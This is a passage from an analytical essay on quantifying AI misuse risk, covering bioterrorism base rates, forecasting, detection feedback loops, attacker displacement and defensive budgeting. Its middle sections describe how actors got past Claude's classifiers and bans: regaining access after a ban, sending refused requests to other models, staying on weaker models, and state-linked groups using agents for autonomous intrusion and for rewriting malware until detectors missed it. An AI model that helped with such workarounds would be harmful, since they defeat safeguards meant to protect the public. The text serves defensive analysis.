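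A company can't judge how large a risk is just from knowing that a model has crossed a threshold. If two equally capable models cross the same threshold, but one is available to 1,000 vetted scientists and the other to 100 million people, the second probably poses much more risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* makes the related criticism that companies can't know how much their safeguards reduce risk if they don't measure it. Jackson and colleagues found that many thresholds for cyberattacks rested on benchmarks or narrow scenarios with little connection to evidence about real attacks.

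Companies also differ in what they promise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, lists 12 companies with safety policies. Eight of those policies include conditions for halting development. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it doesn't commit to following those recommendations if other companies don't.

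### Few attempts and no epidemics

There is a small record of terrorists seeking biological weapons. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws on a database of attempts by violent groups and individuals to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on W. Seth Carus's history of biological terrorism and crime in the 20th century.

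| Cases counted | Attempts | Weapons acquired | Share acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database, all four types of weapon | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| Database, all types, individuals only | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Database, biological | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Database, biological, individuals only | 48 | 10 | 21% |
| Carus, terrorists interested in biological weapons | 14 | 8 | 57% |

The success rates are probably too high because failed attempts are easier to miss than successful ones. If Carus's count left out 26 failures, the true rate would be 8/40, or 20%, the same as in the database. Acquiring a weapon is also different from killing people with it, and most of the agents that terrorists have pursued do not spread from person to person. So we can infer little from these figures about the chance that someone who wants to cause an epidemic will succeed.

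Official counts can miss most attempts. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving ricin, a poison made from castor beans, in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts he interviewed believed more than ten people a year intended to use it, over 30 times as many. Police may not publicize a plot they stop, and a plot that someone abandons may go unnoticed.

How much a model could raise the risk of a deliberate epidemic depends mostly on why so few people have tried to cause one. If most potential attackers don't want to, a model that makes it easier will change little. Al Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists toward weapons that aren't contagious, such as chemicals and anthrax, and COVID-19 does not seem to have increased their interest in biological weapons. A contagious disease could also kill an attacker's own supporters, which may deter groups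 more than lone individuals.

If difficulty is what stops would-be attackers, AI could increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. Some of Righetti's sources thought that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible. Righetti estimates that of the people willing to spend a month trying to make a biological weapon, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. Help that shortened the work could therefore matter a lot, but only if it produced results before most novices gave up.

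### Estimating a risk that no one can count

Righetti estimates the risk from lone actors, meaning individuals or groups of up to five people who aren't working for a terrorist organization or a state. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. His model multiplies six factors:

1. the number of people in each group, such as biologists with laboratory PhDs or science graduates
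2. the share who could make a virus in a working laboratory
3. the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles and avoid arrest
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a release would start an epidemic
6. the number of people it would kill

Righetti then imagines an AI system that helps users plan an attack and adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. The number of capable people rises 11-fold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. This is mainly because most of the newly capable people aren't specialists, and he judges non-specialists less likely to try.

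Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute separately surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams and colleagues, 2025). The experts in that survey considered a future in which AI matched a top team of virologists at answering questions about laboratory problems.

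| Forecast | Event | Yearly chance before the AI advance | Yearly chance after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone actor | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers, median | Epidemic caused by a lone actor | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers had read Righetti's analysis, which may have anchored their answers, and Righetti used results from the institute's survey to choose some of his inputs. The forecasts also cover different events. The median expert in the institute's survey thought the risk would fall back to 0.4% if leading models stayed under their developers' control, with strong safeguards, and companies had to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

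The experts were also wrong about timing. Most expected AI to become this capable after 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 had matched the team of virologists by April 2025. A conditional forecast can still be useful when its condition is met earlier than expected, but people who underestimate how fast AI is improving may also misjudge what it will let attackers do.

Righetti's forecasts are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% before the AI advance and 0.15% to 13% after it. One of the hardest factors to estimate is how many people would try. He found about two comparable cases in 30 years, which suggests a rate of roughly 0.01 attempts per million science graduates per year. If he instead assumes that people would try to cause an epidemic about as often as Americans try to assassinate their president, the rate is about 0.1. Since the factors are multiplied together, switching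 between these rates changes the estimated risk tenfold.

Waiting for more evidence won't settle the question soon. The chance of 20 years without an epidemic is 97% at a yearly risk of 0.15% and 81% at a yearly risk of 1.05%. After 20 such years, an analyst who first thought these two risks equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of about 45%. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without an epidemic, under unchanged conditions, to rule out a yearly risk of 1%.

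### Why rare attacks can dominate the harm

The case for acting on such uncertain estimates depends on how severe the harm could be. In Righetti's model, the expected toll rises from about 2,000 deaths a year before the AI advance to 14,000 after it, though nearly every year would have none. He values the increase at about $100 billion a year and judges that it would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. A defender who ranked threats by the number of past attempts would put this one near the bottom.

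The sizes of terrorist attacks have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme attacks cause much of the total harm. One common model is a power law, in which attacks become rarer by the same factor each time the death toll rises tenfold. Suppose that over 40 years, terrorists carry out 1,000 attacks that each kill at least ten people, and that attacks become 25 times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. On average, the deadliest 1% of these attacks would cause about a quarter of the deaths.

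An analyst can extend this pattern to attack sizes that have never occurred, but the result depends on the part of the curve with the least data. The table compares a steady decline with one that steepens above 100 deaths, where attacks become 50 times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths.

| | Steady decline | Steeper above 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with at least 10 deaths | 1,000 | 1,000 |
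| Attacks with at least 100 deaths | 40 | 40 |
| Attacks with at least 1,000 deaths | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Attacks with at least 3,000 deaths | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Chance of at least one attack with 3,000 deaths | 29% | 12% |

Forty years of data could hardly show whether the expected number of attacks was 0.8 or 1.6, but the chance of an attack on the scale of September 11 more than doubles.

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) fitted several models to the largest attacks in a global terrorism database and repeatedly resampled the data to measure the uncertainty. The September 11 attack was nearly six times as deadly as the next-worst attack in the database, but they estimated an 11–35% chance that at least one attack that deadly would have occurred between 1968 and 2007.

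The result held with only the data up to 1998. Before September 11, an analyst with worldwide data on the size of attacks could therefore have seen that an attack that killed thousands was plausible, even though the record of foreign-born terrorists in the United States contained almost no sign of it. The analyst still would not have known where, when or how it would happen.

This method is much less reliable for epidemics. If the steady decline in the table continued indefinitely, an attack with a million deaths would have a yearly chance of about one in 400,000. Righetti's estimate for lone actors is hundreds of times higher, even before the AI advance. The estimates differ because a bomb kills people near it, while a contagious disease can keep spreading. Data on bombings can't show which estimate is closer to the truth, so the argument for preparing for epidemics depends mainly on biology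 and expert judgment.

### Vivid scenarios and endless lists

A detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking one group to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group to estimate the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although every flood in its scenario would also count in the first group's.

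Analysts can reduce this error by estimating the chance of success at each step and multiplying these chances together. If an attack has six steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole attack has only a 26% chance. But multiplying can understate the risk, because a person who succeeds at one step may be more likely to succeed at others. Suppose that a fifth of attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance at each of two steps, while the rest have a 10% chance. On average, 26% succeed at each step, so treating the steps as independent gives a 7% chance of completing both, when the correct figure is 17%. For this reason, Righetti raised his estimate of how often novices would overcome practical obstacles if they had already succeeded in the lab.

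Forecasters also need to say exactly what they are predicting. In a 2005 survey for US Senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. In 2007, insurgents in Iraq attached chlorine tanks to truck bombs. The forecast looks right if those attacks count, but much too high if the experts meant a catastrophe. Righetti's model and the institute's survey avoid some of this ambiguity by using numerical thresholds.

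Another objection is that analysts can invent any number of scenarios. A defender who prepares for each one will run out of money, and one who gives each a small probability may get an absurd total. For example, 1,000 scenarios with a yearly chance of 0.1% each would imply about one catastrophe a year. If no catastrophe has occurred in 20 years, the rule of three limits the total to about 15% a year, or an average of 0.015% per scenario. An empty record can therefore show that a list overstates the total risk, though this limit applies only to the conditions under which the record was made.

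Analysts can also shorten the list by testing models. If a scenario depends on a skill that a model lacks, the company can set the scenario aside until a later model has that skill. Google treats its threshold for harmful manipulation as exploratory because research on that threat is still early. Many scenarios also share steps, so one safeguard may cover several of them. Testing and shared safeguards make the problem manageable, but companies still have to choose which scenarios to test, and they can leave out important ones.

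### Multiplying a historical rate by uplift

When a threat has some history, analysts can combine the record with estimates of AI's effect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, does this for nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers first estimated the risk with little or no use of AI, using threat reports, case studies and expert review. They then estimated how a model with a given benchmark score would change each of the four factors that make up the risk, including the number of attackers.

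Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one kind of attack. They answered once, discussed their disagreements and answered again. Language models playing the role of experts supplied estimates for the other kinds. The researchers drew thousands of random values from each expert's ranges to produce a range of possible harm instead of a single figure.

The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% and the other quantities have no such limit. Disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. The language models' estimates of total risk were lower than the human experts' and had narrower ranges, especially for more capable AI. Those ranges may be too narrow where there is the least evidence.

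An invented example shows how moderate disagreements about each factor can combine into a very large one.

| Factor | Without AI | Cautious expert | Alarmed expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | × 1.2 | × 3 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | × 1.5 | × 5 |
| Chance of success | 10% | × 1.3 | × 2 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | × 1 | × 1.5 |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $234 million | $4.5 billion |

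In this example, the experts' totals differ by a factor of 19, but they disagree most about quantities that defenders can measure fairly soon. A year of good records could therefore resolve much of the disagreement. The cautious expert expects 1,800 attempts a year and the alarmed expert expects 15,000. If defenders count 1,800, the alarmed expert's forecast falls to $540 million, only 2.3 times the cautious one. The count will be less useful if defenders miss many attempts.

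This method needs a baseline above zero, since zero multiplied by any uplift is still zero. For an event that has never happened, an analyst has to build the baseline from its parts, as Righetti did, or start with a prior. Past cases can inform some of the parts, such as how many people would try. Google can also consider how often people have attempted related misuse, and how serious the results were, when it decides whether a model's safeguards are strong enough. But the first model to reach a new capability has no such history, and earlier models may have a low count only because they weren't useful enough to misuse.

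### The biological cases Anthropic found

Anthropic believes its September 2026 report was the first time any company published evidence of potential biological weapons misuse on its own platform. The report describes five cases, all involving working scientists. Anthropic does not say that any of the scientists intended harm, so none of the cases is clearly an attempt, and five selected cases can't be used to calculate a base rate. They can still be used to check whether the company's threat model fit the people using Claude.

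In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned at a military institute, could have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to the covert platform for life scientists whose operator regained access within days of a ban. The platform served dozens of researchers and later sent more permissive models from other companies the requests that Claude would refuse. After the ban, Claude still helped edit the project's research papers, which described the work in less alarming terms.

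In the second case, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all the exchanges took place on its weakest class of models. Anthropic judges that the exchanges provided mainly clerical help and far less uplift than a stronger model would have. In both cases the classifiers worked in the area they were built for but did not stop the research itself.

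The other three cases mostly passed. In about an hour, a reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. Another researcher built a catalog of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones, for a state-supported program with a medical purpose. A third redesigned toxins for a national program and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

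Anthropic had designed its classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons. The researchers in these cases were professionals, much of their work involved new compounds, and the same results could lead to either medicines or weapons. A stricter classifier would have blocked more of this work, but also a great deal of legitimate medical research, because no setting can distinguish between two scientists who ask the same question with opposite intentions.

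The cases therefore revealed a gap in Anthropic's threat model before anyone is known to have exploited it to cause harm. The investigations showed that state-linked scientists doing dual-use research were already going to considerable trouble to reach Claude, a threat that an analyst could otherwise only have imagined. Anthropic separately reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had dangerous uses.

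Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access, combined with classifiers for the most dangerous requests. In May 2026 OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense, a program to help trusted developers prepare for pandemics and biological attacks. Checking a scientist's identity and institution provides information that a classifier can't get from the question alone. But it won't always reveal the purpose of the work, because some scientists may not know it themselves. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

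## When the record of attempts misleads

Even a long record of past attempts misleads if it mainly reflects where defenders looked, if it has no category for what attackers did, if attackers respond to the defenses built on it, or if attacks suddenly become more common.

### Finding what you look for

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers, and whatever the officers find goes into the records. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested an algorithm from PredPol, a large vendor, on drug crime in Oakland, California. Two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas around them. A national health survey, applied to a simulated population resembling the city's, suggested that drug use was fairly even across Oakland. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at roughly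 twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same.

Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As these extra crimes entered the record, the gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted areas kept widening.

In Mic's article *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol said it leaves drug crimes out of its forecasts because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair answer for a vendor that can stick to burglary and car theft, which victims usually report. An AI company can't limit itself to misuse that victims report, because when someone asks a model for malware, there is rarely a victim who knows about the request.

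Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with an urn. It holds a red ball for each recorded crime in one neighborhood and a black ball for each in another. Every day an officer draws a ball to decide where to go, puts it back, and adds another of the same color if the visit turns up a crime. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one neighborhood and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second, although dividing visits in proportion to crime would send 48% of them to the first. If the chances are equal, the long-run split depends on luck and the starting record, so the officer never learns that visits to the two neighborhoods are equally likely to find a crime.

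Suppose an AI company reviews 1,000 suspicious accounts a month, some for malware and some for fraud. It finds that 6% of the accounts it reviews for malware are malicious, as are 5% of those it reviews for fraud. It starts with 50 past cases of each and divides its reviews in proportion to the cases on record. If it split its reviews evenly instead, about 55% of the malicious accounts it found would involve malware. The table shows the share of reviews that go to malware, ignoring random variation.

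| | Company counts all past cases | Company counts only last month's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| After 12 months | 58% | 90% |
| After 24 months | 61% | 99% |

Forgetting old data makes the loop much faster in this example. With a full record, malware's share would take tens of thousands of years to reach 90%, but if the company keeps only one month of records, it almost stops looking for fraud within two years. Ensign and colleagues also found that discarding 1% of the records each round did not fix the loop.

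One correction is to divide the number of cases by the effort spent finding them. If the company spends 900 reviews on malware and 100 on fraud, it will find about 54 malware cases and five fraud cases, or about 11 times as many malware cases. Dividing by the number of reviews gives rates of 6% and 5%. Ensign and colleagues use a version of this that gives less weight to each crime officers discover in places they visit more often. With only 100 fraud reviews, though, the true fraud rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, and a category that gets no reviews can't be corrected.

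Random audits guarantee that every category gets some reviews. Suppose the company sets aside 100 of its monthly reviews, splits them evenly between the two groups, picks the accounts at random within each, and uses only those results to divide the other 900. After two years, it should have found about 72 malware cases and 60 fraud cases in the audits. That puts malware's share at 55%, with a 95% range of about 46% to 63%. The company misses few additional cases by auditing at random here, because the audited accounts are almost as likely to be malicious as the others it reviews.

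Random audits are much less practical for rare misuse. In the earlier example of a service where 130 of 10 million users attempt serious harm in a year, a random audit of 10,000 users would find an average of 0.13 attempts, and investigators would have read the conversations of nearly 10,000 innocent people. The company can do better by sampling moderately suspicious accounts more heavily and correcting for this in its estimate. If it reviews one in 100 of those accounts, it counts each case it finds as 100 cases.

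Tips from victims and outside researchers also help, since they don't depend on where the company looked. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it, even when they generously assumed that people report crime at its true rate everywhere.

After studying the 832 banned accounts, Anthropic expanded its detectors to catch the techniques associated with high risk scores. This was sensible, but the count of those techniques will probably rise next year even if attackers do nothing differently. Anthropic could separate the effect of the new detectors from changes in attackers' behavior by continuing to run the old detectors on a sample of traffic.

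### What a catalog of techniques leaves out

GTG-1002, the Chinese spying campaign, received the maximum risk score even though its list of techniques looked ordinary. Guru and colleagues matched it to 30 techniques across 13 tactics, and several low-risk actors used more than 30.

The campaign was unusual in how its operators connected the techniques. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a set of open-source security-testing tools and let it run them. The agent scouted a network, broke in and stole data, and it decided what to do next and what to take.

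A fixed catalog lists the techniques used in an attack but not how they were combined. Suppose one attacker asks a model for a scanning script on Monday, a tool for stealing passwords on Wednesday and a program for copying files on Friday, and runs each by hand. Another gives an agent a target and has it do all three in an hour. Both attacks get the same three entries. AI did 80–90% of the tactical work in GTG-1002's campaign. With that much of the work automated, a team limited only by human labor could attack five to ten times as many targets, and the entry for each attack would look the same.

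More data of the same kind would not have helped identify the dangerous actors, and other obvious markers were no better. About 80% of the actors in the study used Claude Code, so using an agent did not distinguish the dangerous ones. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. GTG-1002 stood out because the score also measured factors other than its techniques.

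Anthropic is now developing signals for attacks in which the AI carries out many steps or changes course on its own, and is discussing new categories with MITRE, which maintains the catalog. Investigators could also record basic facts about every case, such as how many steps the AI took without human approval, how long the attack lasted and how many targets it covered at once. These fields would start with no history, and analysts could fill them in for old cases only where the original logs survive, because a short summary of an account may leave out the timing.

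New categories will also tend to describe the most recent surprise, so someone still has to read unusual cases in full and look for anything the form has no category for. This work is slow and hard to justify in a month when it turns up nothing.

### Attackers who respond to the defense

Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist might move to another city because the first one has strengthened its buildings. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) criticizes applying to terrorism a method that engineers developed for systems such as nuclear reactors. The method multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and by the damage it would do.

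In one example, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns of the ranking avoids the top two, because defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard. The ranking has therefore made the third attack certain.

An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point objects that this criticism assumes attackers know how defenders assign probabilities. It argues that the criticism, taken to its conclusion, would rule out probabilities altogether and leave analysts with verbal judgments that are just priors. It recommends Bayesian methods instead, in which analysts at least state their priors and update them.

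The objection works against the ranking example, but Brown and Cox give another that doesn't depend on a leak. An attacker is choosing between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. Plan B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so under a conventional analysis, the defender should prepare only for B.

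Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, and then the attacker switches to A. Preparing only for B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Preparing for both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. People who misuse AI can often do this kind of research with few resources, like the developer who sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests.

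Brown and Cox also invented a set of past attacks in which the totals point to the wrong defense.

| | Successful attacks with plan A | Successful attacks with plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better for both kinds of attacker, and A has the higher total only because skilled attackers usually chose it. A defender who sees only the totals will therefore strengthen the defense against A. If that pushes skilled attackers toward B, their success rate could rise from 50% to about 91%. A defender who had recorded each attacker's skill would have seen the danger, though the record includes only 11 skilled attempts at B.

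### A game with two targets

Game theory models an attacker who chooses in response to the defense. Suppose an AI company can run its best classifier on only one of two products at a time, and attackers can't tell which. A successful attack does $10 million of damage through product A and $5 million through product B. The classifier stops any attack on the product it covers. In the past, 80% of attacks went through A.

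| Share of the time the classifier covers A | Average loss per attack if attackers keep their old habits | Average loss per attack if attackers pick the better target |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.0 million | $5.0 million |
| 80% | $2.4 million | $4.0 million |
| 67% | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
| 33% | $5.7 million | $6.7 million |

If attackers keep their old habits, the company should cover A all the time. If they adapt, it should cover A two-thirds of the time, because an attack on either product then does $3.3 million of damage on average, so attackers gain nothing by switching. That share is the solution to 10(1 − p) = 5p, where p is the fraction of the time the classifier covers A.

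Covering A 80% of the time, to match its share of past attacks, is not the best choice in either case. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) reaches the same conclusion in a more general model. It finds that a defender facing chance events should concentrate resources where they do the most good, while one facing a strategic opponent should spread them to protect the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy divides resources proportionally, as is common practice.

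In the game's solution, attackers also have to be unpredictable, and they use A only a third of the time. If they used it more often, the company would do better to cover it all the time. A year of records would therefore show two-thirds of attacks going through B, the less valuable product. A manager who moved the classifier to match those records would cover A only a third of the time, and attackers who noticed would return to A and do twice as much damage as before.

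Real attackers probably include some who adapt and some who don't. With these numbers, the company should cover A all the time if fewer than about 58% of attackers would switch, and two-thirds of the time if more would.

Security agencies have used such models to plan vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and to assign air marshals to flights. But as the Combating Terrorism Center points out, many of these models assume that both sides are fully rational and informed, which they rarely are.

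### How often attackers switch

Criminologists use the term "displacement" when offenders move to another target, place or method. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. Displacement was the exception, and when it occurred, it was smaller on average than the reduction in crime from the measure. Sometimes crime also fell in places or categories that the measure did not cover.

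Terrorists seem more willing to switch. CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates crime prevention programs, summarizes a review of five studies of the metal detectors and passenger screening that airports introduced in the early 1970s. The measures led to about six fewer hijackings in each period studied, but about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, such as bombings and hostage-taking. The overall effect was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so the balance may differ today. Incident counts are also a poor measure of harm, since a hijacking and an assassination can kill very different numbers of people.

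The closest parallel to an account ban may be a police operation against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock other sites offline by flooding them with traffic. Police seized 49 web addresses in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the sites in the first wave came back, with a median return time of one day. All of the sites in the second wave came back, with a median of two days.

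The operation's first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, for about six weeks at most, and the second wave had little effect on attack volume. The sites that reopened had lost 80–90% of their visitors. Counting only the sites that returned would leave out these effects and make the operation look like a failure. A company that wants to know whether its bans work should therefore measure what returning actors manage to do as well as how many return.

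Together, these studies suggest that displacement depends on how much the attacker wants the result and how easy the alternative is. Someone who casually asks a chatbot for a phishing email may give up after a refusal. A scam center or a state agency probably won't, so the company should assume from the start that such actors will adapt.

The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 had AI agents rewrite its malware whenever security products detected it. Having to build a new tool once security companies learned to detect the old one used to slow attackers down. With the agents rewriting the malware, GTG-20006's human operators mainly had to refine the process. Anthropic concludes that this shifts the burden back to defenders, because a capable group could, at least in theory, replace its tools faster than defenders can detect them.

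To see why speed matters, suppose defenders need ten days to detect a new tool and the group needs 30 days to replace it. The group then has an undetected tool for ten days out of every 40, or 25% of the time. If agents cut the replacement time to one day, the share rises to ten days out of 11, or 91%. Even if defenders then halve their detection time to five days, the group still has an undetected tool 83% of the time.

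When a group uses an AI company's model to alter a tool repeatedly until nothing detects it, the company can see a pattern in the requests that a security vendor can't. If the group moves to a model that it runs on its own computers, the company can no longer see the group's requests.

### Rates that don't hold still

In November 2025, an analyst could reasonably have treated agent-run hacking campaigns as something that well-funded state groups might do. Ten months later, every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated was running them, so a reference class limited to state groups was already out of date. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) likewise describes attackers moving from basic prompts to autonomous teams of agents. Because Anthropic selected its cases, they show how widely the method has spread but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

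Japan is a rare case with monthly figures. In *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), its Personal Information Protection Commission counts the reports it received of recent personal data leaks caused by unauthorized access.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
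| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

By comparison, Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 reports for the whole previous fiscal year.

Some of the jump may come from reporting. The figures are preliminary, and when a contractor handles data for other companies, the contractor and its clients may each report the same leak. On October 7 the commission also issued a public warning about large leaks, *「大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について（注意喚起）」の公表（令和８年10月７日）* (2026), which may have prompted companies to check their systems. But the commission also received 22 reports of leaks affecting more than a million people in those 16 days, compared with 19 in the previous six months. Leaks that large are harder to overlook, so the most likely explanation for most of the rise is a real surge in attacks. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that many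 of the attacks used AI tools, though the number is unclear.

When rates change, analysts often give old data less weight. In the gamma-Poisson update, they can do this by halving both of the prior's parameters each month before adding the new figures. The next table shows the results of applying several methods to the Japanese data up to the end of September.

| Method | Forecast for October 1–16 |
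|---|---|
| Average of April to September | 111 |
| Each month counts half as much as the next | 137 |
| September's rate continues | 162 |
| September's rate grows as much as it did from August | 215 |
| Actual reports | 830 |

Discounting improved the forecast only slightly. September had the highest rate so far, and a weighted average can't exceed its highest input, so no choice of weights could have produced a forecast above 162. Discounting is better suited to gradual change, such as the rise from May to September.

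Discounting old data also throws away information. In the earlier ransomware example, 12 attempts in six months gave a range of about 6 to 21 per half-year. If the company used only the last two months, with four attempts, the range would widen to about 3 to 31. The problem is worst for rare disasters. If data lose half their weight every year, an attack from ten years ago counts for about a thousandth as much as one today, which is a serious mistake when a few extreme events cause much of the harm. Discounting also sped up the feedback loop in the example of malware and fraud reviews, so a company that discounts old data has more need of random audits.

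Change-point detection is a way to detect when a rate shifts. One simple version uses a running score. Suppose reports normally arrive at ten a day and a defender wants to know quickly if the rate doubles. Each day the defender adds the number of new reports to the score and subtracts 14.4, a figure between the old rate and the doubled one. If the score falls below zero, the defender resets it to zero, and if it reaches ten, the defender investigates. With 9, 12, 18 and 21 reports on four successive days, the score would be 0, 0, 3.6 and 10.2, so the defender would investigate on the fourth day.

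If the reports are independent, this rule gives fewer than one false alarm every 1,000 days on average and usually detects a doubling within two or three days. At October's average of 52 reports a day, the alarm would have sounded on the first day. A similar score tuned to detect a 20% rise, with the same limit on false alarms, would need about five weeks. If a company normally sees only two attempts a month, even a doubling could take several months to detect.

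Real reports often arrive in clusters, which causes more false alarms. A leak at one contractor with 20 clients could produce 21 reports and set off the alarm by itself. After a genuine alarm, the defender has to find out why the rate changed, decide which old data to set aside, and estimate the new rate from a few days of reports.

An alarm also can't sound before the change. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a US military system for forecasting conflicts. It found that simple models based on past values could come close to the target of 80% accuracy while missing every start and end of a conflict. Suppose a country has one war in 100 months, from month 41 to month 60. A forecast that each month will be like the last is right 97 times out of 99, but its two errors come when the war starts and when it ends.

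Defenders can sometimes see the cause of a change before its effects. When a more capable model comes out, or someone publishes software that reproduces a state group's methods, a company can widen the range of its forecasts immediately instead of waiting for the count of attempts to rise. But it would have to judge which releases matter, because if it restarted its record after every release, it would never have enough data to estimate a rate.

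## How to divide defensive effort

A defender should spend the next dollar, or the next hour of an investigator's time, wherever it averts the most expected harm. For one measure against one threat, the harm averted in a year is

attempts × chance of success × harm per success × share of the harm that the measure prevents

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the first three terms to estimate how much harm AI models add to cyberattacks. An article on Nieman Watchdog, a journalism website, applies much the same formula to counterterrorism and calls a measure cost-effective if its benefit outweighs its cost.

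The total size of a threat is a poor guide to where the next dollar should go, because it doesn't show how much that dollar would reduce the threat. Defenders can cheaply halve some small threats, but nothing they can buy would do much to reduce some enormous ones.

Akbari and MacKenzie's *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (2025) applied this kind of rule to 16 hazards and 52 possible projects in Iowa. By their figures, human disease accounts for about 88% of the state's expected losses of $7.62 billion a year, and floods for about 3%. Yet the best set of projects included a $24,000 flood project at every budget they tried. That project would save roughly $42 million a year if it cut flood losses by 20%, as they assumed for top-graded projects. None of the 52 projects dealt specifically with human disease. The only four that addressed it at all helped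 a little with all 16 hazards, and two of those four were worth buying even with a budget of $600,000.

Returns also fell quickly. The first $5 million of projects cut expected losses by $3.08 billion, and the next $55 million cut them by only $80 million more. Akbari and MacKenzie had to guess how effective the projects were by converting the state's letter grades into percentages. Other conversions mostly changed which marginal projects were chosen.

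### Four threats and one budget

Suppose an AI company is deciding where to spend its next $1 million. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Threat | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year | Share the next $1 million prevents | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat scams | 20,000 | 10% | $20,000 | $40 million | 10% | $4 million |
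| Returning influence operation | 10 | 20% | $1 million | $2 million | 20% | $0.4 million |
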